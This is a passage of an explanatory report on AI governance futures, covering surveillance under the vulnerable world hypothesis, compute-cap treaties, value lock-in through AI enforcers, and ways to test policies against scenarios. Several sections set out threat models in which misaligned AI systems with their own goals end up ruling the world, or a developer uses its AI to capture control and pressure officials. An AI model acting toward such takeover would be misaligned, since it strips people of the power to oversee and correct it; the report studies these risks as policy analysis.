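Watching individuals mainly helps with Type 1, and would not stop two superpowers from fighting. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could be a case of Type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. As long as training such a system takes an enormous data centre, an authority needs to watch only a few companies and states. If people could one day train one on a home computer, the danger would become Type 1. Much of the disagreement about lockdown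 is about whether that will happen.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even a yearly risk of 1% would leave only about a 37% chance of getting through a century without devastation. An authority that cut the yearly risk by nine-tenths would raise that chance to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰).

But nobody knows that the risk is 1%. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it is, and otherwise no risk. The chance of a safe century is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 87%. The authority would raise it to about 98%, a gain of 11 percentage points, which is a fifth of the earlier 54. Bostrom makes the same point more generally: the strength of this reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis.

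### The high-tech panopticon

As an example of very intensive surveillance, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design that let a guard look at any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time. If the wearer seems to be doing something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can ask for an explanation, request a better view, or send a drone or the police.

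People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them, and both people and software monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use the system.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. That price would be hard to reach, because it allows only 1.6 cents per hour of video and sound to pay for the device, network, storage and analysis. But Bostrom expects falling prices to make the system affordable soon, and thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

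A country could reach total surveillance gradually. People might accept one useful device after another, to catch child abusers or get cheaper insurance, until the authorities only had to connect them. Or a disaster could frighten governments into building the whole system at once. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

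By then it might be too late, since the system would take many years to build and someone could publish a recipe for mass destruction in an afternoon. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

### What AI changes

Secret police forces have never had enough people to watch everyone. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 180 people in a country of some 16 million. It also had a huge network of informants, opened letters and bugged flats, but it still had to choose its targets. Following one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four watchers working 40 hours each, so following 8 billion people would take more than 33 billion watchers.

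AI removes most of this shortage. Software can listen to every call in any language, read every message, and pass on only the few that seem to matter. It can also watch all the camera footage that nobody used to look at.

AI would also change the politics of surveillance, because a government would need far fewer people to cooperate. The Stasi depended on tens of thousands of employees, and an officer who disliked an order could work slowly or warn a friend. Plotters with obedient AI would similarly need fewer soldiers for a coup. A government that used AI for surveillance would still need people to decide how to respond to alarms, possibly a great many alarms.

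### Eight million innocent suspects

Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction. The authority has software that recognises 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will find 990 of the plotters and miss 10. Because plotters are so rare, even this low error rate will flag 8 million innocent people, and only about one suspect in 8,000 will be a plotter.

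Before arresting anyone, the authority could check the people it flags again by another method. If every check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a few more checks would clear nearly all the innocent suspects.

| Number of checks | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 8,000,000 |
| Two | 980 | 8,000 |
| Three | 970 | 8 |

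This is the best reply to the objection, but the checks would probably not be independent. A chemistry teacher who buys unusual materials and reads about explosives may look suspicious every time. Each check also clears a few real plotters, and 30 are free after three checks. If any one of the 30 could destroy a city, the authority will be tempted to act on weaker evidence and so detain more innocent people. Even Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent people for every plotter would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 80,000, roughly one-eightieth of the rate in the example.

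How often the software makes mistakes also matters. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of people each year, and an officer needs an hour for each case, about 4,000 officers working 40 hours a week could review them all. If it wrongly flags 0.1% each day, the reviews would take 1.4 million officers, and a typical innocent person would come under suspicion about once every three years. Bostrom also suggests showing anonymised footage to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if at least ten are worried. Doing this for 8 million alarms would require 800 million viewings.

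Some real systems do much better than 0.1%. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning about 3 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts, or roughly three per million. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, though ten cases are too few to establish a pattern. At the same rate, scanning everyone on Earth once would produce about 25,000 false alerts.

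But the police had an easier task than finding plotters, because their software compares each face with photographs of people on a list. Nobody has a list of the people who will attempt mass murder, and so few people have ever tried it that there would be few examples to train software on.

### Controls on chips and data centres

An authority could start by controlling only chips and data centres. Controlling research and publication as well would go further, and total surveillance further still. *60+ Possible Futures* includes both ends of this range. In "Successful Treaty", world leaders agree on a limit for AI computation far below the dangerous level and enforce it strictly, whereas the world government in "Surveillance" also listens in on research meetings.

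The most detailed plans for the milder controls come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four trajectories for the world. In one, "Light-Touch", governments mostly leave AI companies alone. In another, "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In a third, "Threat of Sabotage", rival countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project they consider dangerous.

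Barnett and Scher favour the "Off Switch and Halt" trajectory, in which countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work, and then stop it, perhaps for decades. The table shows how they rate each trajectory's risks. "Bad lock-in" means getting stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
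|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are subjective judgements by people who want a halt. That makes the "medium" for lock-in more telling, because even they rate the halt no better on that risk than leaving companies alone.

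The institute later drafted a treaty to carry out a halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the newer draft, is much more specific. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. The agreement would let people keep using those models but not train them much further.

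To enforce the limits, governments would have to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a hobbyist could hardly break the ban by accident. Inspectors would visit the facilities, install cameras, measure the power supply, and sometimes rerun a computation to check that the owner had described it honestly.

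Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. New chips would be easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

The draft would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council and require both to consent to a surprise inspection of a suspected site. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies on each country's spies to make up for this gap.

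Controls like these would barely change daily life. An inspector in a data centre learns what the chips are doing, but has no reason to know what people say in private.

### Controls on research and publication

A fixed limit on chips gets weaker as programmers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. About a year later, it would cover a good gaming computer, which has perhaps a sixth of an H100's power, and the authority would be inspecting computers in people's homes.

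The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting the research that makes AI more efficient. The ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training it across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it.

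Enforcement would mean watching people as well as machines. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. If the head of the treaty's technical body saw a security risk, they could immediately widen the definition of restricted research for up to 30 days.

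The later controls are imposed, the harsher they have to be. The draft focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research. Anthropic estimates that a year later AI was leading about a quarter of the company's research. An authority that wanted to stop AI progress now would also have to check what people were asking existing models to do, which would bring it much closer to reading everyone's messages.

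### Surveillance of everyone

Total surveillance becomes hard to avoid if the milder controls fail and the danger is real. Scher and colleagues do not want it. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers effectively and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. Their research ban is best read as an attempt to make total surveillance unnecessary. If secret research continued despite the ban, governments would have to choose between accepting the risk and watching far more people.

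No government runs anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but several already use AI to watch people on a large scale. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in December 2025 that China was using AI in censorship, policing and the courts. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent supporters of Hamas. By contrast, since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious cases. It has also banned using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

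AI developers can sometimes refuse to help with surveillance. In February 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Such a refusal has limited effect because a government can turn to another supplier or download an open-weight model.

These governments were looking for wanted criminals, critics and unwelcome visitors, not trying to prevent the end of civilisation. This suggests that a government with a more powerful surveillance system might use it for the same purposes.

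### Abuse and lasting tyranny

Bostrom accepts much of this objection. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lived differently. People who felt they were always being recorded might also become bland and guarded. Even a system that stayed switched off would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could turn it on.

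He replies that designers could build in protection. Several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each official might see only the information a task required. He adds that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a cruder one built in a panic. But the protection would last only as long as the bodies stayed independent, and a ruler who controlled the police could pressure all of them.

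The economist Bryan Caplan worries more about how long such a tyranny could last. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited, he observes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not endure. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China relaxed their rule after a dictator died and his successors lost faith in the old system, partly because of the example of richer, freer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours and no foreign army to fear. Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that one will arise within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He also warns that extreme fear of some other disaster could persuade people to accept it.

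Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a treaty that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They answer that the present course is far more dangerous, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten of them, might hold power that nobody could ever take away. This is a good reply only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It also defends chip controls better than total surveillance, since countries in a treaty would remain separate and could leave it.

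How much risk of tyranny is worth taking depends on the size of the danger. Someone who considers permanent tyranny exactly as bad as devastation should accept a lockdown that cuts the yearly risk of devastation from 1% to 0.1% only if it adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of tyranny. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the world is vulnerable, the limit falls to about 0.2 percentage points.

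*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* does not claim to settle whether total surveillance is justified. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Bostrom's plan as a supposed "one-size-fits-all antidote". When a reader objected, the essayist agreed that Bostrom was arguing only "pro tanto", meaning that he had offered a reason in favour that other reasons might outweigh.

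### Doubts about the urn

In the urn metaphor, invention is random, but critics can fairly reply that inventors usually know roughly what they are trying to make, and that designing a bicycle does not lead to an engineered virus. If scientists can tell which areas are likely to hold a black ball, governments can guard those areas and leave everyone else alone.

Bostrom accepts that people may partly foresee what a new technology will do. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and suggests that the balls may have different textures, so people can feel something of what they are about to draw. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that foresight is reliable enough. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because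 they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

The example shows that experts can badly misjudge a danger, but these experts knew they were testing a bomb. It supports wide safety margins around known hazards more than watching everyone. In biology, for instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that no laboratory needed its own machine. Employers could also check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous germs. Bostrom suggests starting with measures like these, though he warns that they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

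## How long each future would last and what it could turn into

A bad future that ends after ten years is a different problem from one that never ends. A techno-pastoral world might break down within a generation, while a company that controlled superintelligence might stay in charge indefinitely. One future can also turn into another, so planners need to know what each could become as well as what life in it would be like.

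### Lock-in

Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become so hard to change that it may last indefinitely. Under the more exact definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a feature of the future locks in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. This definition covers both human extinction and a ruler who could give up power at any time but almost certainly never will.

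"AGI and Lock-In" argues that AGI, defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to lock in a wide variety of values. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper argues that this is feasible but says much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

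In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government that wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts it in charge of robot police and soldiers, and stores copies of it in many places. If a dispute comes up centuries later, officials can start up an original copy and consult it, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

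This works only if the institution preserves its goals, its enforcers stay loyal, and no outside rival is strong enough to overthrow it.

### Preserved goals

Storing the goals is the easy part. An institution can keep several copies of its data and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of containing a particular error, the chance that most of them have it is about 0.03%. With five copies, that chance falls to about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents also protects the data from fires and earthquakes.

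An AI has a harder time keeping the same goals while it learns about a changing world. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, points out that firms, cities and nations can last more or less forever, but their values often change. Software doesn't die either, yet it "consistently rots". An AI that has run a country for 200 years may understand "democracy" differently than it did when its makers tested it.

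Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up fresh copies of the original AI for every important decision, briefing each one differently, and letting them discuss the answer. But each copy would have to learn what had happened since its makers stored it, and its verdict could depend on who summarised those 200 years. An institution that feared this enough could ban philosophy and new technology to prevent unfamiliar questions from coming up. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate. A techno-pastoral world with a guardian AI might therefore be unusually easy to lock in, since the guardian would face few changes it had not already considered.

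### Loyal enforcers

AI enforcers would be more loyal than soldiers and officials only if their makers could reliably give them the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this easier than a company in a race would. It would need only human-level AI, and it could test each system slowly and expensively because no competitor would overtake it. If nobody solved the problem, they expect that AI systems with their own goals would probably end up ruling the world, and ordinary politics would not return.

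AI enforcers also wouldn't grow old. Caplan thinks totalitarian governments softened largely because their leaders died, but Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons, so loyal enforcers would probably help them more than longer lives would.

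### No outside rival

Foreign powers have ended several regimes that were meant to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. A world government would have no foreign enemies unless it met an alien civilisation, and it could watch its own people to stop a rival from forming.

At first this would be extremely expensive. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use cost about $10 an hour. At that price, giving each of 8 billion people a full-time AI watcher would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times world GDP. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 600 for the cost to reach 1% of GDP. At the past rates of decline that Finnveden and colleagues cite, this would take one to four decades.

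Hanson doubts that a single power would dominate. He finds it easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals, and he thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could lead to permanent rule, in which a single AI suddenly leaps far ahead of everyone else. The leading developers are closely matched for now, which supports Hanson. But MacAskill argues that lock-in could happen without a single dominant power. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each country could entrench its own regime, and rival countries could build AI systems to enforce a permanent treaty between them.

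These arguments show that lock-in is hard to rule out, but they give little idea of how likely it is. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in, but he listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### From retreat to lockdown

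A retreat could become a lockdown after a narrow escape. Suppose people in a techno-pastoral world discover that one community had spent three years secretly rebuilding a chip workshop and was a month away from restarting AI. People who had put up with a few inspectors might now accept searches of every barn and school. The inspectors would have a good reason to keep their new powers, because another community might already be trying.

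Inspectors could reduce this danger by monitoring only the few machines that advanced chips require. Lawmakers could also put an expiry date on every emergency power. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law should expire after 19 years. A successful modern example is Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, which countries set up under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that.

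Expiry dates don't help much if renewal becomes a habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979. It lapses each year unless the president renews it, and Carter's successors kept renewing it for more than four decades.

### From lockdown to capture

A lockdown could turn into capture by the company that runs the software it depends on. After a near miss, the authority might give one company control of the whole surveillance network because that company's AI was the best available and there was no time to set up a second system. The company's executives could then see which officials wanted to cancel the contract, and could warn or blackmail them. The head of the authority could also seize control by making the systems obey him personally.

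A lockdown makes capture easier if the law forbids everyone but the authority from building advanced AI, because no rival can then close the lead of whoever runs the authority's systems. MacAskill sees the same danger in plans to slow AI by leaving its development to a single project, which could become extremely powerful.

To prevent this, governments could buy police and military AI from several suppliers and have legislatures and courts, as well as the executive, oversee it. They could also require the systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and limit even senior executives' access to them. However, using several suppliers would give more organisations the technology that the lockdown is meant to restrict.

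### From capture to lockdown or a guarded retreat

A developer that had captured control might impose a lockdown when it learned that a rival was about to catch up, and its leaders might sincerely describe this as a safety measure. Countries that make essential chips or chip-making equipment, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, could still resist by withholding supplies, but they would lose this bargaining power once the developer had its own factories.

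A guarded pastoral life could begin later, once the company no longer needed customers or workers. Its leaders might decide that everyone else would be happier, or at least cause less trouble, without AI, and leave a guardian to stop anyone from rebuilding it. MacAskill raises the more disturbing possibility that rulers who could choose the preferences of future generations would not need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

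Disagreement among the company's leaders could prevent this, and so could an earlier agreement that made its AI answer to several governments. Once the guardian took over, perhaps nobody could change its instructions, so this retreat could last as long as the company's control would have.

### What durability does to probabilities

An example with invented numbers shows why duration matters. If the chance of leaving a future is *q* in every decade, the chance of still being there after *n* decades is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the future lasts 1/*q* decades on average. Suppose the initial chances are 60% for a retreat, 30% for a lockdown and 10% for a single-developer future. Multiplying each chance by that future's average duration gives the expected number of decades spent in it.

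| Future | Starting chance | Chance of leaving per decade | Still there after 50 years | Average duration | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 60% | 30% | 17% | 33 years | 20 |
| Lockdown | 30% | 10% | 59% | 100 years | 30 |
| Single developer | 10% | 5% | 77% | 200 years | 20 |

At the start, a retreat is six times as likely as capture, but the expected number of years spent in each is the same. If a year under one company's control is worse than a year of low-tech life, planners should put more effort into preventing capture than preventing a retreat. In general, they should give a lasting bad outcome more weight than its starting probability alone would justify.

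The expected number of years spent in each future depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the single-developer future had a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance per decade of ending once it began, it would last 50 years on average and account for 5 expected years. A planner should try several rates of ending and see whether the decision changes.

What each future turns into also affects the result. Suppose the world begins in a retreat, and its 30% chance of leaving each decade is split into 10% for lockdown and 20% for something freer. Suppose also that half of all exits from lockdown lead to capture, and that the world never returns to an earlier future. After 50 years, the world has a 17% chance of still being in retreat, a 21% chance of being in lockdown, and a 3% chance of being controlled by one developer. Someone who chose the retreat for its freedom would have to take the risk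 of lockdown into account.

All of these calculations assume that the chance of leaving a future stays the same over time, in which case every future eventually ends. A lockdown with a 10% chance of ending each decade has only a 0.5% chance of surviving for 500 years. MacAskill thinks rulers could avoid this by reaching what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who were secure for 10 years use the time to make themselves secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on.

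If a lockdown's chance of ending were 10% in the first decade and then halved every decade, it would have an 82% chance of lasting 50 years and an 81% chance of lasting forever. More than half of its total chance of ending would fall in the first ten years. Opponents would therefore have to act early, perhaps before most people thought the lockdown was permanent.

The chance of leaving could also rise. Officials might become complacent, or a techno-pastoral people might forget why their ancestors gave up AI.

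### Viatopia and the long reflection

People who don't know which future is best could aim for one that keeps many good futures possible. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a route. His provisional list of what such a society might need includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn it.

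None of the three futures clearly combines abundance, protection against disasters, and the ability to change course. Lockdown and capture leave too few people able to change course. A voluntary retreat does better on this, since people could take up AI again, but it gives up much of the abundance and some of the protection.

The best-known proposal for a viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then spend centuries or longer working out what is worth doing before taking any irreversible step, such as settling other star systems.

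Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* objects that small everyday choices add up to irreversible changes within a few decades. Preventing them for centuries would take something close to a world government. People would also get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Ord calls this a straw man in the comments on Wei Dai's 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence and let ordinary technology and choices continue. This answers much of Hanson's objection, but keeping everyone from building superintelligence for thousands of years would still take a lot of policing.

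In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) worries that people would get worse at thinking during a long reflection. If economic growth stopped, they could gain only at one another's expense, and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. Larks notes that Japan made no great advance that he knows of while it was closed to the world. One country is weak evidence, and Larks admits that a long reflection might not stop growth at all.

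Dai's worry is nearly the opposite of Hanson's. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and unaware of their own incompetence, so they might end the process too early out of overconfidence. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that nobody has explained who would decide when the reflection was finished. It also points out that making the world safe enough to begin reflecting might require the same irreversible decisions about government and AI that people were supposed to think over first.

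Expiry dates would help with Hanson's worry, because the reflection would end unless people chose to continue it, but they would make Dai's worse. A 2,000-year reflection with a renewal vote every 20 years would have to win about 100 votes in a row. To have even a 50% chance of winning them all, it would need a 99.3% chance of winning each one. If renewal were that certain, the votes would offer little protection against a permanent regime. If each vote had a 90% chance of passing, the reflection would last about 200 years on average. A 40-year pause would need only one renewal, but it would give people far less time to think.

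## Testing a plan against the three futures

Nobody can test a plan such as a 40-year pause on superintelligence in the real world before adopting it, but planners can test it on paper. They write down the plan and its assumptions, imagine it at work in each future, record where it fails, and revise it. They then test the revised plan against all three futures again, because a change that fixes a plan in one future often damages it in another.

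The officials have already revised their testing rule once, because it covered only AI systems that developers sell. It now also covers systems that developers keep for themselves. The revised rule will work only if developers admit to having such systems, a court can make them obey, the testers stay honest, and there are developers to test.

In the single-developer future, the company ignores the court, so the officials add a power to cut off the electricity of any developer that refuses a test. In the lockdown future, the testers work for the authority, which uses that power to shut down an opposition party's AI. The officials then require a judge's order for every cut-off. In the techno-pastoral future, nobody has developed anything for twenty years, and parliament has closed the testing office to save money. When one community secretly builds a chip workshop, nobody is left who knows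 what to look for. A small permanent staff would fix that cheaply.

The judge's order has a bigger drawback as a repair, because the company keeps improving its AI while the judge deliberates. The officials can stop amending the rule once they know which failures remain and are willing to accept them.

### Two methods from RAND

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a formal version of this check, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army around 1990. Planners list every assumption behind an existing plan, including those that seemed too obvious to write down. They then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change a good deal without them, and vulnerable, meaning something plausible could make them fail during the life of the plan.

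The testing rule assumes that data centres need electricity, which is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. It also assumes that a court can make a developer obey, which is both load-bearing and vulnerable. For such an assumption, planners look for shaping actions, which make it more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Buying the government's AI from several suppliers would be a shaping action, since a state that doesn't depend on one company can more easily enforce a ruling against it. The power to cut off electricity is a hedge against a developer disobeying the court. Planners also choose signposts, events that would show the assumption is beginning to fail.

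Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described another RAND method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the unknowns, and then search the results for what the failures have in common. They therefore write their scenarios near the end, as descriptions of the conditions in which the plan fails.

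RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's long-term plan became very expensive mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then look for amendments that dealt with that combination.

Robust decision making needs a model of what a plan would do in each future. Engineers have good models of reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of a company that has just built a superintelligence, and simulating a guess a thousand times doesn't make it more reliable. For AI, the most useful part of the method is asking which combination of conditions would make the plan fail.

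### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone who proposes a policy to test it by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the scenario is doing what best serves their own interests. If no one can write such a scenario, the group considers that a serious warning about the policy.

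One of its examples is the goal of beating China to AGI. Suppose the United States succeeds, and China declares a national emergency and expects to have its own AGI in a year. The United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China a licence, or enjoying the economic growth. The goal of getting there first doesn't help the United States choose between these options. Retraining programmes run into a similar problem. Office workers who lose their jobs to AGI might retrain for manual work, but the same AI could soon design robots that do that work too.

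Making developers liable for harm would work poorly in the world of *AI 2027*. By the time the leading company begins to distrust its best system, a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect what the company did next. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might reduce misuse, or help as part of a larger package.

The group has also changed a plan of its own this way. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before anyone had the technology to verify compliance. The group added a crash programme to build that technology, and came to think this was one of the first things governments should do.

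A policy can pass the test and still be a bad one. The group compares the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should demand the blueprint, but it isn't enough on its own to win the builder the contract. Writing a detailed story can also make the writer too confident in it, because people tend to think events are more likely when they are easy to imagine. One reader objected that real leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be misleading.

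The writer also chooses the story, and someone who favors liability can invent a world where it works. Failing to write a convincing story is therefore stronger evidence against a policy than succeeding is for it. Planners can guard against this bias by testing the policy in several futures picked beforehand, or by having other people play the rivals.

### Three plans and nine invented scores

Suppose a team is comparing three plans. Under the central project, only one government-backed project may build the strongest AI. Under the verified slowdown, countries slow AI development together and check on one another. Under wide release, developers let anyone download their best models. The team scores how well each plan would do in a world heading towards each of the three futures, from 0 (disastrous) to 100 (as good as anyone could hope). All the numbers are invented.

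| Plan | Retreat | Capture | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central project | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Verified slowdown | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Wide release | 20 | 70 | 70 |

The central project does worst in capture because whoever took it over would have no rivals. Wide release does well there, since many people would have models nearly as good as the leader's. But it does badly in a retreat, because people who wanted to live without AI could never collect all the copies. The slowdown is weakest in lockdown, because an authority could take over its inspectors.

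The slowdown scores higher than the central project in all three futures. If the team trusts the scores, it can drop the central project without arguing about which future is most likely.

The team can't choose between the other two plans as easily, because both average about 53 if the three futures have equal weight. It could instead compare their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The slowdown has a regret of 0 in retreat, 10 in capture and 30 in lockdown. Wide release has a regret of 40 in retreat and 0 in the other two. A team that wants to minimize its worst regret would choose the slowdown, whose worst regret is 30, compared with 40 for wide release.

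Unequal weights can reverse that choice. If retreat has a weight of *w* and the other two futures share the rest equally, the average scores are

slowdown: 60*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 10*w*

wide release: 20*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 − 50*w*

These are equal when *w*, the weight on retreat, is one third. Wide release is better if *w* is lower, and the slowdown is better if it is higher.

Two planners who agree on every score and probability could still choose different plans if one weights the futures by their chance of starting and the other by the expected years spent in each. With the starting chances from the earlier example about duration (60% for retreat, 30% for lockdown and 10% for capture), the slowdown wins by 54 to 40. With the expected years (20, 30 and 20), wide release wins by about 56 to 51.

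A plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a plan to build a secret resistance network, which scores 90 in lockdown and 0 in the other futures. Nobody would choose it, but the best score in lockdown is now 90, so the slowdown's worst regret rises to 50 while wide release's stays at 40. Wide release now has the lower worst regret, although neither plan has changed.

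The team might want a robust plan, one that does acceptably in every future. Only the slowdown qualifies if the minimum acceptable score is 40, and no plan does if it is 50.

The plan may also change which future arrives. Under wide release, for example, somebody might use a downloaded model to cause a disaster that turns people against AI. If wide release moved 10 percentage points of probability from capture to retreat, the plan's average would fall by five points, and it would no longer be tied. The team would then need a separate set of probabilities for each plan.

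A score table is therefore not enough to choose a plan. A team that publishes one should explain its choice of weights and decision rule, and should preferably make that choice before seeing which plan it favours. Otherwise, anyone who already prefers a plan can find a respectable rule that selects it.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed plan so far for the arrival of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project released it on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), and the launch post, *AI 2040*, describes it as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

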